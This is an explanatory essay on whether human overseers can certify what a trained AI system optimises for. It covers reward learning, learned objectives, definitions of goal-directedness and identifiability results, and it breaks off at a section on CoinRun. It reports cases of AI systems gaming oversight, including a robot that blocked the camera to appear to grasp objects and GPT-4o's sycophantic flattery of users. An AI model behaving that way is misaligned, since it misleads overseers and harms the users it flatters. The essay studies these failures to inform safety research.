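# Whether human oversight can certify what a learned system optimises for

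## Training signals, learned objectives and certificates

A learned system gets its behaviour from training or selection, whereas an ordinary program follows rules that a designer wrote. The programs behind chat assistants are learned systems, as are many programs that play games or control robots. Engineers choose a task, a score and a procedure that adjusts the program until the score rises. Nobody writes down how the finished program should pick its next word or move, so people learn what they have built largely by watching it. They judge some of its behaviour and use those judgements both to train the system further and to decide whether it is fit for use. A central problem in AI safety research is whether people can establish from these judgements what the system is aiming at, if it aims at anything.

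An overseer here is any person or group whose judgements shape or authorise a system's behaviour, such as a contractor who compares two answers or a company committee that approves a release.

### How training selects behaviour

The training signal is the score by which training selects among possible behaviours. In reinforcement learning, the kind of training that matters most here, the system acts and receives a numerical reward. A learning algorithm then changes the system's parameters so that actions with higher reward become more likely. In an arcade game the reward can come from the game itself, but most of what people want has no such built-in score. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of scrambling an egg. A person can tell a well-scrambled egg from a bad one, but would struggle to write a formula that does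 the same from a robot's sensor readings.

Their solution was to train on human approval. The agent (the program that acts) begins more or less at random. The method takes pairs of short video clips of its behaviour, each one to two seconds long, and shows them to a person, who picks the better clip, calls them equal, or declines to compare them. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to give every moment of behaviour a number, so that the totals for the clips predict the person's choices. If the totals for clips A and B are R_A and R_B, the reward model's probability that the person prefers A is

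P(A over B) = exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B))

Equal totals give a probability of one half, a lead of 1 gives about 73 per cent, and a lead of 3 about 95 per cent. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices as well as possible. Meanwhile the agent trains on the reward model's numbers, as it would on a game score. The person then judges clips of the agent's new behaviour, and the reward model changes again.

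The method uses very little human time. In OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons. These took the evaluator less than an hour, while the robot accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The evaluator therefore saw only a small fraction of the robot's behaviour. For the rest, the training signal was a prediction of approval, extrapolated from the clips the evaluator had watched.

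Developers of chat assistants use the same principle with more reward signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company gives the model a prompt, rates its responses, and updates the model to make higher-rated responses more likely. The rating combines signals for correctness, safety, agreement with the company's written account of how its models should behave (the Model Spec), and whether users like the answers.

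Overseers mainly see a system's outputs, and often only part of what matters about them. The standard versions of the robot tasks that Christiano and colleagues used penalise large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. The researchers removed the penalty because a person watching a video cannot see torque. In the arcade game Qbert, the agent trained on real human choices never learned to beat the first level, and the researchers suspect that the short clips people had to judge were confusing.

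Overseers also have test results. Before a release, OpenAI runs the model on standard sets of questions, has experts talk to it, checks how it responds to malicious users, and tries it with a small number of real users. All of these checks record behaviour. A developer can also examine the network's internals, but these are very large arrays of numbers, and working out a purpose from them is itself a research problem.

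Human oversight may well get harder. In the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) argued that AI systems can attempt harder and harder tasks as they progress, while the difficulty of the tasks humans can reliably evaluate stays roughly the same. His example was a model that writes an entire code base, which may contain many subtle bugs. People already miss plenty of bugs in code that other people wrote.

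### Four things that can come apart

Suppose two parents want their daughter to understand what she reads. They hire a tutor, who listens to her read aloud for half an hour a week and approves when she is fluent. But a child can read a page fluently and understand very little of it, so the tutor may approve even when the daughter has not understood.

The tutor leaves a chart for the other six days, with a gold star for every ten pages read. The stars are a rough substitute for the tutor's approval. A girl who skims will earn stars for reading that the tutor would have interrupted.

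We also can't tell from the stars what the girl herself wants. She may want the stars, or she may want the fifteen minutes when her father sits next to her while she reads. As long as he sits there every evening, the chart fills up at the same rate either way. If he goes away for a week and her mother awards the stars by phone, the girl will keep reading if she wants stars and stop if she wants company.

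We can distinguish what people want, what overseers approve, what training rewards, and what the trained system optimises for, which is its learned objective. Each can differ from the next in machines as well, and researchers have examples of each mismatch.

Evaluators can approve of behaviour they don't want. OpenAI describes a robot that was meant to grasp objects but learned to place its manipulator between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to the evaluators to be grasping it, and they approved. Because the researchers knew the robot wasn't holding the object, they could address the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture, which made depth easier to estimate.

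A larger case came in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT. The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The standard tests generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' response. The released model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions, and the company began to withdraw it within days. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse. The people who approved of the model were the people it was meant to help, so overseers can approve of the wrong thing even when they are the intended beneficiaries.

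A reward model trained on a judge's approval can be wrong even when the judge makes no mistakes. Christiano and colleagues tested this in the game Pong by replacing the human judge with a program that always preferred the clip with the higher game score. When they collected comparisons only at the start of training, the reward model captured only part of the true reward. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence. The researchers concluded that people need to keep giving feedback as the agent's behaviour changes.

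The standard illustration of the step from reward to learned objective is a thought experiment. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) imagine an agent that learns to navigate mazes and gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door. The doors in every training maze are red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn exactly the same reward, and the reward alone cannot lead training to favour one over the other. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent might go to the door or, just as competently, to the red objects.

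Hubinger and colleagues distinguish what a system is optimised to do from what it optimises for, and they warn that a system may not optimise for anything. A bottle cap keeps water in the bottle because a designer searched for a shape that would, but the cap does no searching. What has to happen inside a system for it to count as optimising is disputed. This warning about optimisation also applies to the cases above. GPT-4o's flattery shows how the model behaved, but it is compatible with several learned objectives or with none.

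### Evidence and certificates

Watching a system behave well on many occasions gives overseers evidence about it. A certificate is stronger because it guarantees that a stated property holds over a stated range of situations. *On the Formal Limits of Alignment Verification* (Agarwal, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, illustrates the difference with programs that sort lists. However many lists a program has sorted correctly, those results cover only the lists tested, whereas a proof based on how the program works shows that it will correctly sort every list it can accept.

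A long record of success does not prove that a program is correct. TimSort is the default sorting program in Java, Python and Android, and de Gouw and de Boer estimate that it runs on billions of devices. It had worked well for years, but when researchers tried to prove it correct, they could not, because it contained a fault.

*Verifying OpenJDK's Sort Method for Generic Collections* (De Gouw, de Boer and colleagues, 2017) explains how Java's sorting program, TimSort, could crash. TimSort finds stretches of the list that are already in order, extends them if they are too short, and keeps their lengths in a small reserved block of memory until it merges them. The block is big enough if every length is greater than the next two added together, because few stretches are then needed to cover even a huge list. To maintain this rule, the program checked only the last three lengths. Take the lengths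 120, 80, 25, 20 and 30. The program merges 25 and 20, which leaves 120, 80, 45 and 30. The last three satisfy the rule, so it stops, although 120 is less than 80 plus 45. On a specially built list of 67,108,864 items, such violations accumulate until the program needs 41 places where Java had reserved 40, and it crashes. Java's maintainers had already enlarged one of the reserves after an earlier bug report, but this did not fix the underlying fault.

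De Gouw and colleagues repaired the program and proved that the repaired version finishes without crashing on any input. The proof took more than two million steps of inference, thousands of them by hand. They did not prove that the list comes out sorted, so their certificate covers every input but only one property. *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, by Beckert, Schiffl and colleagues, reports a fuller certificate, a proof that the other sorting program in Java's standard library is correct.

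A certificate's scope consists of the situations it covers, the property it certifies and the assumptions it relies on. The assumptions are easy to overlook. Bloch (2006), in *Extra, Extra*, recalls a binary search program (a method for finding an item in a sorted list) that was faulty even though the computer scientist Jon Bentley had proved it correct and tested it. The program adds two positions in the list to find the midpoint, and *A Survey of Binary Search* notes that on very large lists the sum can exceed the largest number that the machine's integer type can hold. A proof about ordinary whole numbers does not cover this case. Programmers have since argued over whether the fault lies in the algorithm or in the integer type, and therefore over what the proof established.

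A procedure that issues certificates is sound if it never passes a system that lacks the property, and complete if it passes every system that has it. Suppose a checker runs a sorting program on a thousand lists and passes it if all of them come out in order. This checker is complete, because a correct program will always pass, but it is unsound, because a program with a rare fault may pass too. A checker that requires a valid proof of correctness is sound, but it is incomplete if it rejects correct programs for which nobody has found a proof.

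A checker can easily be sound or complete if it need not be both. Bertrand Meyer, a software engineer, points out in Communications of the ACM that a checker that rejects everything is perfectly sound and one that accepts everything is perfectly complete. He thinks soundness matters more, since a missed violation usually does more damage than a false alarm, but adds that programmers soon abandon a tool that raises too many false alarms. He also stresses that both terms depend on first deciding what the checker is for. If a bank's fraud filter is meant to pass only honest purchases, blocking an honest customer merely makes it incomplete. For the customer, who thinks of the card as a guarantee of being able to pay, the same filter is unsound.

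That prior decision is easy for sorting because everyone agrees on what a sorted list is. Agarwal observes that no comparable definition exists for a system that does what people want, and regards this lack as permanent. Whether or not it is permanent, overseers of a chat assistant have to take their standards from something other than a formal specification.

### Norms, welfare and the two gaps

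Many of those standards are social norms, which are rules of conduct that members of a group expect one another to follow and are prepared to enforce. For example, people expect each other to queue, and they object when someone pushes in. A rater who marks an answer as rude, or as too blunt for a person in mourning, is usually applying norms that no instruction sheet contains.

Welfare is how well the members' lives go. It differs from how well they expect their lives to go, since a whole village can trust a remedy that makes people ill. It also differs from how well the group survives, since a group can grow and outlast its neighbours while most of its members are miserable.

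Norms are a source of standards, but they also result from a selection process. Some practices spread and persist while others die out, and nobody designed most of the ones that remain. Hubinger and colleagues loosely compare training to biological evolution, which selects organisms for reproductive success but produced humans who often decide not to have children. The case of norms is even less clear, because scholars disagree about what the process selects for. It may retain practices that members believe serve their goals, or practices that help one group outlast another, and neither kind necessarily promotes welfare.

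Of the three steps between what people want and what a system optimises for, the middle one, from the overseers' judgement to the training signal, is the easiest to check. Engineers can show a person fresh clips and compare the person's choices with the reward model's predictions. The other two steps allow no such direct comparison. The step from the training signal to the learned objective is hard to check because different objectives can earn the same reward in every situation that anyone has examined. The step from what is good for people to the overseers' judgement is hard to check because overseers judge by what they can see and expect, and how the overseers' standards relate to welfare is itself in dispute.

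## What it means for a system to optimise for something

Overseers cannot certify what a learned system optimises for unless they know what would make such a claim true. Researchers define optimisation in several ways, and the same system can count as optimising for different things under different definitions.

### Four definitions

Under the behavioural definition, a system optimises for an outcome if it acts as though it were maximising what economists call a utility function, one that gives the outcome a high score. The definition doesn't depend on what is inside the system. It draws on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do.

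The mechanistic definition is about a system's internal workings. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score highly on an objective that it explicitly represents. A chess program that works through possible moves and scores the resulting positions would qualify. Training is also a search, through possible settings of a network's parameters, so there are two optimisers if training produces a network that itself searches. Hubinger and colleagues call the training algorithm the base optimiser, the network a mesa-optimiser, and the network's learned objective the mesa-objective.

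It isn't obvious what counts as representing an objective. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) proposes that researchers separate the form of a goal representation from its meaning, as linguists do with sentences. An overseer might find a structure in a network that functions as a goal and still not know which outcome it stands for.

The interventional definition is about what a system would do if the world worked differently. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) define agents as systems that would change their policy (their rule for choosing actions) if their actions influenced the world in a different way. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three icy squares and chooses left or right, but a quarter of the time it slips the opposite way. The cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time, so the mouse gets it with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25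 × 0.1 = 0.7 by choosing right, and 0.3 by choosing left. Suppose experimenters then put the cheese on the left 90 per cent of the time and give the mouse enough trials to learn this. If it switches to choosing left, it was going right because of the cheese. A rock that happens to fit a pipe perfectly stops the water, but it isn't an agent, because it wouldn't change shape if the pipe were wider.

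Finally, under the selectional definition, a behaviour is for an outcome if the outcome explains why the behaviour persisted. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise. Animals have hearts because pumping blood kept their ancestors alive, so hearts are for pumping blood, not for making noise. Hubinger and colleagues call this a system's purpose. Selection comes in degrees. *The selfish machine* gives computer viruses as a marginal case, because the most infectious ones survive but computer viruses often don't mutate.

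### Why the behavioural definition needs limits

Without further limits, every system satisfies the behavioural definition. Take any policy π that picks one action in each situation s, and define a function that rewards exactly those actions:

U(s, a) = 1 if a = π(s), and 0 otherwise

For any policy, we can define a function U that gives a score of 1 when a system does what the policy would do and 0 otherwise. The policy always gets the highest possible score, so it maximises U. By this standard, as Hubinger and colleagues point out, a bottle cap optimises for behaving like a bottle cap. A broken machine also maximises a function of this kind, so we learn nothing about a system from being told that it maximises some function. We can't use U to predict what the system will do in a new situation either, because we would already have to know what it does there to work out what U rewards.

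One remedy is to let the function score only states of the world, such as whether the mouse has the cheese, and not actions. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) takes this approach and also measures how well the function fits the system's behaviour. The measure is how much better we can predict that behaviour by assuming that the system optimises the function than by guessing at random. An adjustable parameter allows for systems that pursue the function imperfectly.

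Suppose a mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting model of a cheese-seeking mouse gives that choice a probability of 0.8. The logarithm of the probability this model assigns to the mouse's actual choice averages 0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2 = −0.50, compared with ln 0.5 = −0.69 for a coin-flip prediction. The mouse's goal-directedness is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure reflects how unlikely the performance is to be an accident, whether it is good or bad.

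Another remedy is to penalise complicated functions. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) describe a system either as a device, by listing which inputs lead to which outputs, or as an agent, by giving the function it optimises. They use Bayes' rule to calculate how probable each description is, given the system's behaviour. A function that merely lists the system's own actions should gain nothing over the device description. Kenton and colleagues object that the method can't work when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, since any description of it is already very short. They add that the method considers only what the system actually does, so it might wrongly count the rock in the pipe as an agent.

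With either remedy, somebody still has to choose which variables or functions to consider. The mouse, for example, might be after this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems like this that goal-directedness is not an objective measure. MacDermott and colleagues accept part of the point. They say that their score reflects the evidence the chosen variables provide, and that a system may score misleadingly low if it is pursuing something nobody thought to measure. I think such measures can still be useful for oversight, because a certificate has to name the property it covers anyway, but overseers can't rule out a goal that isn't on their list.

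### Applying the definitions

Even a thermostat meets some of these definitions and not others. We can predict its switching well by supposing that it is trying to keep the room at 20 degrees, so it passes the behavioural test. It fails the mechanistic test because it may represent the target temperature on a dial but doesn't search through possible actions. Kenton and colleagues imagine replacing the heater with a device that cools the room. The thermostat would switch as before, so on its own it doesn't count as an agent. Its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as one. If we treat design as a kind of selection, the thermostat is for keeping the room warm.

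A lookup table could store a strong chess program's reply to every possible position. It would play exactly as the program does, so no behavioural test could tell them apart, but it would do no searching. If we changed the rules so that checkmate lost the game, the stored replies would stay the same, so the table would fail the interventional test too. Whether winning is the table's function depends on its history: it is if someone kept those replies because they win games, but not if the entries are random and happen to be good.

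The definitions can give different goals for the same animal. A mouse that finds its way to cheese passes the behavioural test for cheese-seeking, and if it learns a new route when the cheese moves, it also passes the interventional test. It meets the mechanistic definition if its brain compares possible routes, but not if it just follows a habit. On the selectional definition, however, the behaviour is for reproduction, because the mouse's appetite for rich food persisted by helping its ancestors survive and breed. Yet the mouse might well keep eating something that tasted like cheese even if it caused infertility.

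Language models are a harder case because their apparent aims change with the prompt. The same network may help one user to win an argument and then play a character who wants to lose one. We can fit a different function to each conversation, or a single function that includes the instructions. MacDermott and colleagues recommend including the instructions for such systems, and warn that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little. On the mechanistic definition, the network might contain a general search procedure that takes its objective from the prompt, and that objective may last only as long as the conversation. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of criteria for agents, includes a scale for how well a system keeps a goal. A system with no goal representation scores 0, one that can restate a goal but easily drifts from it scores 1, one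 that keeps a goal within a single context scores 2, and one that keeps it through distractions scores 3.

Under the interventional test, whether a language model counts as an agent depends partly on how it is supposed to find out that the effects of its actions have changed. Kenton and colleagues say that a policy learned by reinforcement learning generally isn't an agent once training ends, because it would need retraining to adapt to such a change. They treat the training process as the agent instead. But a language model can read about the change in its prompt and adjust at once, without any update to its parameters. If nobody tells it, it may carry on as before.

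### Why a trained system need not pursue reward

On the selectional definition it is tempting to say that a system trained on reward is for getting reward. Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argues that we shouldn't infer from this that the system is trying to get it. In a simple form of reinforcement learning, taking action a in situation s and earning reward R leads to this update:

change in parameters = η × R × ∇ log P(a | s)

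Here η sets the size of the step, and ∇ log P(a | s) is the direction of change that makes the action more likely. The reward determines how strongly the update reinforces whatever computation produced the action. It need not be an input to the network, and it is usually not used after training. Suppose a robot earns reward for picking up litter. The update might strengthen a tendency to approach crumpled paper, and the formula doesn't require the robot to have any concept of reward. Turner similarly argues that people who never think about genetic fitness can't come to value it, because there is no such thought to reinforce.

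This shows that a trained system need not pursue reward, but it still might. A system that knew enough about its own training might work out which actions would score well and take them, and the updates would then reinforce that reasoning along with the actions. Engineers can also build systems that plan by predicting reward, and those systems pursue predicted reward by design.

### Is natural selection a good analogy?

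Much of the argument about what training produces relies on a comparison with evolution. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* describes this comparison as central to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The argument is that evolution failed to make people put reproduction first, so there is little reason to expect training to do better at instilling its own objective. The dialogue *The Standard Analogy* includes the claim that the concept of fitness appears nowhere in our motivations. It also includes the reply that the differences between evolution and training don't affect the lesson.

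Critics think the differences between evolution and training matter a great deal. Evolution influenced what people value only indirectly, by selecting genomes, which shape brains, which then learn from experience. Training adjusts the network itself. Our distant ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution could not favour those who valued it, whereas a language model can pick up concepts such as honesty from the text it learns from. On this view, training is more like a person's upbringing than the evolution of the species.

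I find this a persuasive objection to predicting AI outcomes directly from human evolution. But the upbringing comparison still leaves a gap between the reward and what people learn to care about. Most people would refuse to press a button that maximised their brain's reward signal for ever if it also killed someone they loved.

A related prediction is that AI capabilities will suddenly jump as human capabilities did. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, Pope argues that the human jump happened for reasons specific to evolution. Each generation of animals learned a great deal, but its learning was lost when it died, whereas AI training keeps what a system has learned. The loss was never total, since some animals learn from their elders. *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* objects more broadly that fully explaining one development in human history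 is no reason to stop using evolution as evidence for anything, and that few historical comparisons would survive such a strict standard.

*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* argues that training for a task is more like breeding animals than like evolution, because somebody chooses the traits. This seems closer to what AI developers do, although a breeder who selects dogs that are calm at shows may get dogs that are calm only there. *The evolution argument sucks* questions whether evolution failed at all. A stronger drive to reproduce might have meant fewer humans alive today, because other things people care about also help children survive. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that Yudkowsky and Soares offer no theory that data could refute.

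Some of this disagreement is about definitions. Human behaviour can serve reproduction very well, as the selectional definition requires, even if reproduction isn't an objective that people represent and search for ways to achieve. Hubinger and colleagues claim only that evolution is an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof. I think that is about right. Selection for one thing can produce a system that pursues another, but we can't infer from the human case how often training will do so.

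### Measuring goal-directedness in language models

Measurements on real models avoid some of these arguments, though they mostly concern goals that the researchers supplied. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, wanted to separate a model's willingness to pursue a goal from its ability to achieve it. Their score is

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (achievable result − random result)

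where the achievable result is what the model would get if it made full use of its abilities. Suppose random choices produce a 15 cm tower, the model's abilities would allow 17 cm, and it builds 16 cm. It scores 0.5.

In one task, a model was given three to five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high, and had to build the tallest possible tower from two of them. It could measure a block as often as it liked, but each reading had a typical error of 10 per cent. The researchers separately asked the model to measure single blocks and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers to estimate how tall a tower it could build if it measured as carefully in the full task. They tested eight models, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks.

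Most of the models weren't fully goal-directed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, but every model took fewer measurements when measuring was just one step in a larger task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but then measured each one only once. Encouragement in the prompt helped only somewhat. These models date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are weak evidence about current models. A more basic limit is that the test can't distinguish a model with only a weak goal from one that training has given a competing goal, such as finishing quickly, since either could score low.

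In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for other influences on a model's behaviour. They had OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B move through grids towards a goal square, with the whole grid visible to it. On average, 97.3 per cent of its moves were optimal on 7-by-7 grids, falling to 78.7 per cent on 15-by-15 grids. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

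The researchers then added a key. When the key opened a door on the way to the goal, the model succeeded in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, making the key useless, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves went towards the key. They suspect that the model associates keys with progress because of the games described in its training data. So a model can do almost perfectly on the goal it was given while something else also influences its behaviour.

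A model that makes a wrong move may still be pursuing the right goal with a mistaken picture of the grid. To check, Arghal and colleagues trained a second network to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. On average, 82.5 per cent of the model's moves were optimal for the reconstructed grid, including 57.9 per cent of those that were wrong on the real one. This is some evidence that many errors came from bad information rather than the lack of a goal, but it isn't strong, because the moves fitted the real grid slightly better overall than the reconstructed one. Simple attempts to alter the relevant internal activity also failed to change the model's behaviour reliably.

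### What a certificate would have to assert

A selectional certificate would be a claim that training retained the system's behaviour because it led to a particular outcome. Developers are well placed to check this because they control the training signal and can record it. But in the red-door mazes, the certificate would hold for both a door-seeking agent and a red-seeking one, so overseers couldn't use it to tell which one they had.

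An interventional certificate would guarantee that, after learning of any change within a stated range, the system would switch to whatever actions now brought about the outcome. This would include changes that may never occur. The certificate would have to specify how the system learns of a change and whether "the system" includes its training process, because a guarantee that depends on retraining is of little use to someone running a frozen copy.

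To issue a mechanistic certificate, overseers would have to show that the network runs a search, that the search uses a particular objective, and that no other objective steers what the system does. According to *Towards a solution to the alignment problem via objective detection and evaluation*, this would require detecting every objective, including any that develop while the system is in use, before the system achieves it, and judging whether pursuing it would turn out well. To stop monitoring the system, overseers would also need a guarantee about its future objectives. Showing that a network contains no search wouldn't settle whether it optimises for something, since a lookup table can behave just as a searching system does.

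Behavioural certification would mean establishing that, across a stated range of situations, the system acts as if it were maximising a particular function of stated variables. This is the closest of the four to what overseers already test. But other functions may fit the same behaviour equally well and imply quite different actions outside that range, so certification would also require ruling those out.

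## Why behaviour does not single out an objective

An objective is identifiable if the available observations rule out every rival objective. Behaviour alone generally doesn't identify a trained system's objective, and a very small example can show why.

### A coin in a corridor

A corridor has five cells, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. An agent starts each episode in cell 3 and makes two moves, each one cell to the left or right. The coin is always in cell 5, and the agent always walks right twice and picks it up. An overseer, who sees every move perfectly, wonders whether the agent wants the coin or wants to reach cell 5. By Bayes' rule, each episode changes the odds between the two hypotheses as follows:

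new odds = old odds × P(moves | agent wants the coin) / P(moves | agent wants cell 5)

Both hypotheses give the same moves the same probability, so the likelihood ratio is 1. An overseer who starts at even odds will still be at even odds after a million episodes. The episodes are evidence against other hypotheses, though. An agent that moved at random would go right twice in only a quarter of episodes, so ten such episodes in a row multiply the odds against random movement by 4^10, or about a million.

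If the coin is in cell 1 instead, an agent whose objective is to reach the coin goes left, and one whose objective is to reach cell 5 goes right, so a single episode distinguishes them. Even if each agent started in the wrong direction one time in twenty, the first move would shift the odds between the two objectives by a factor of 0.95/0.05 = 19.

Suppose the agent goes left and the overseer concludes that it wants the coin. The corridor also has a lamp, which has been on in every episode. A third possible objective is to get the coin when the lamp is on and to reach cell 5 when it is off. This objective implies the same moves as "get the coin" in every episode so far, including the one with the coin in cell 1. The overseer can turn the lamp off and try again, but other features of the corridor might matter, such as the colour of the floor or the time of day. Thirty features with two settings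 each have more than a billion combinations. For any untried combination, some objective differs from "get the coin" only in that combination.

The overseer can reasonably consider the lamp objective less likely because it is more complicated, but that judgement is part of the odds they started with, and the episodes did nothing to support it. Faster computers wouldn't help, because the missing information isn't in the data. Computability sets separate limits.

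### Many rewards fit one policy

Inverse reinforcement learning is the attempt to infer from behaviour a reward function that would explain it. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) characterises the set of all reward functions for which a given policy is optimal. Under each of these functions, the policy's action in every state leads to at least as much expected future reward as any other action. Suppose an agent in the corridor goes right until it reaches the wall and then stays there, and at each moment earns a reward that depends only on which cell it is in. Rewards of 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 make this policy optimal. So do 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and any other rewards that never fall from left to right. Even five zeros work, because every policy then earns the same reward.

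Some of these differences are harmless. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied a way of changing a reward function that leaves the best policy as it was. It is called potential-based shaping:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here the agent takes action a in state s and lands in state s′. The discount γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and the potential Φ gives each state any number we like (zero for states that end the episode). Suppose the coin gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, and Φ is 10 for cell 2 and 0 everywhere else. Stepping into cell 2 now gives a bonus of 0.9 × 10 = 9. Stepping out gives a penalty of 10, which is discounted to 0.9 × 10 = 9 because it comes one move later. The detour gains nothing, and the agent still does best by going straight to the coin. Along any route the added terms cancel,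 apart from the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't change. But someone who read this reward function might think the agent cared far more about cell 2 than about the coin.

Engineers use shaping to speed up training, for example by rewarding progress towards a goal. If they gave the bonus for entering cell 2 but forgot the penalty for leaving it, the agent could collect more reward by stepping in and out for ever. Ng and colleagues traced some well-known bugs to bonuses that lacked a matching penalty. They also proved that shaping and multiplying all rewards by a positive number are the only changes sure to preserve the best policy without further knowledge of the environment.

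It matters little if an overseer can't tell a reward function from its shaped version, because the same actions are best under both, wherever the coin is and however the agent moves. The lamp objective is dangerous because it favours different actions in a situation that may well arise. Agarwal makes the stronger claim that two networks with identical outputs on every possible input can still differ in whether they are aligned. Swapping two neurons, along with their connections, does change a network's internal activity but not its outputs. But the systems Agarwal cites agree in training and diverge elsewhere, so they don't support a claim about systems that never diverge.

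How much remains undetermined depends on the kind of data. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) determined how much for several kinds, assuming unlimited data. An agent that always acts optimally reveals only which actions are best, so an observer cannot distinguish between rewards that make the same actions best. An agent that makes mistakes can reveal more if it makes worse mistakes less often, according to a known formula, because its error rates then show how much better one action is than another.

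Comparisons can be more informative still. If a judge compares every possible pair of clips of behaviour, however short, and makes errors that exactly follow the formula Christiano and colleagues used for their reward model, the judge's choices determine the reward for every step that can occur. If the judge prefers clip A 73 per cent of the time, for example, we can work out that A's total reward is higher by 1. A judge who never erred would reveal less, because always choosing A shows only that A is better. When the judge compares only whole episodes from the start, the choices again cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping.

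When chat assistants are trained, however, people make the comparisons, which therefore give information about what people want, not about the objective the system has acquired. To learn about that objective, overseers mostly have to rely on the system's behaviour. They could ask the system which of two clips it prefers, but they would have to assume that its answers reflect the objective it acts on.

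Skalse and colleagues also found that a reward function can fit an agent's behaviour perfectly in one environment and be useless in a slightly different one. For example, suppose a slippery step lands the agent in cell A or cell B with equal probability. One reward function gives 10 for landing in A and nothing for B, and another gives 5 for either. The step is worth 5 on average under both, so the agent's choices can't show which one it has. If the floor changes so that the agent lands in A 90 per cent of the time, the step is worth 9 under the first function and still 5 under the second. An agent offered a safe reward of 6 instead would then refuse it under the first and accept it under the second. The researchers proved that with data of this kind, the inferred reward is essentially unconstrained wherever the new environment's probabilities differ from the old ones. The problem disappears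 if rewards can depend only on the current state and action, not on where the step lands, but the overseer has to know that rewards are restricted in this way.

### Goals and errors of planning

These results assume that the overseer knows how well the agent pursues its reward. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops this assumption. The paper concerns machines that try to infer what humans want, but its argument applies just as well to humans watching a machine. It describes an agent by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. Observers see only the resulting policy, p(R).

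The agent that walks to the coin may like coins and plan well, or it may hate coins and always pick the action that is worst by its own standards. Moving the coin doesn't distinguish these cases, because the reversed preference and the reversed planning cancel wherever the coin is. A third possibility is that the agent cares about nothing and has a planner that produces these particular moves whatever the reward.

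Choosing the simplest explanation does not generally identify the agent's objective. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. We can turn a program for the coin-lover into one for the perverse coin-hater by putting a minus sign in front of both the planner and the reward. This adds almost nothing to its length, so the two explanations are about equally simple. The explanation that the agent cares about nothing is among the simplest, because every explanation must contain enough information to reproduce the agent's moves, and this one contains hardly anything else. The argument depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the true explanation is the shortest.

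Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the explanation people would find reasonable is more complicated than these degenerate ones. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected what they would pay for goods. A full explanation of this behaviour would have to separate preference from bias in each price, and explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. The example makes the conjecture plausible, but they don't prove it.

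People still routinely attribute goals to each other, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions about what counts as sensible behaviour, which they can't have learned from observation alone. Overseers of a trained system can also bring in assumptions. For example, they know that training reinforced whatever led to the coin, and may think such training is unlikely to produce an agent that hates coins. That argument is reasonable, but it relies on knowledge of how training works.

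Even if an agent would act the same way under every explanation of its behaviour, which one is right matters as soon as someone improves the agent's planning. If a system writes insecure code because it can't find the flaws, more time to think should improve the code, but if it is aiming at something else, the extra time may only make it better at that.

### The CoinRun experiments

CoinRun is a simple video game that resembles the corridor with obstacles added. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced it to test whether agents can cope with levels they haven't seen. The character starts on the far left, and a single coin lies on the far right. The only reward is for collecting the coin. A level ends when the character gets the coin, when it hits an obstacle and dies, or after 1,000 time steps.

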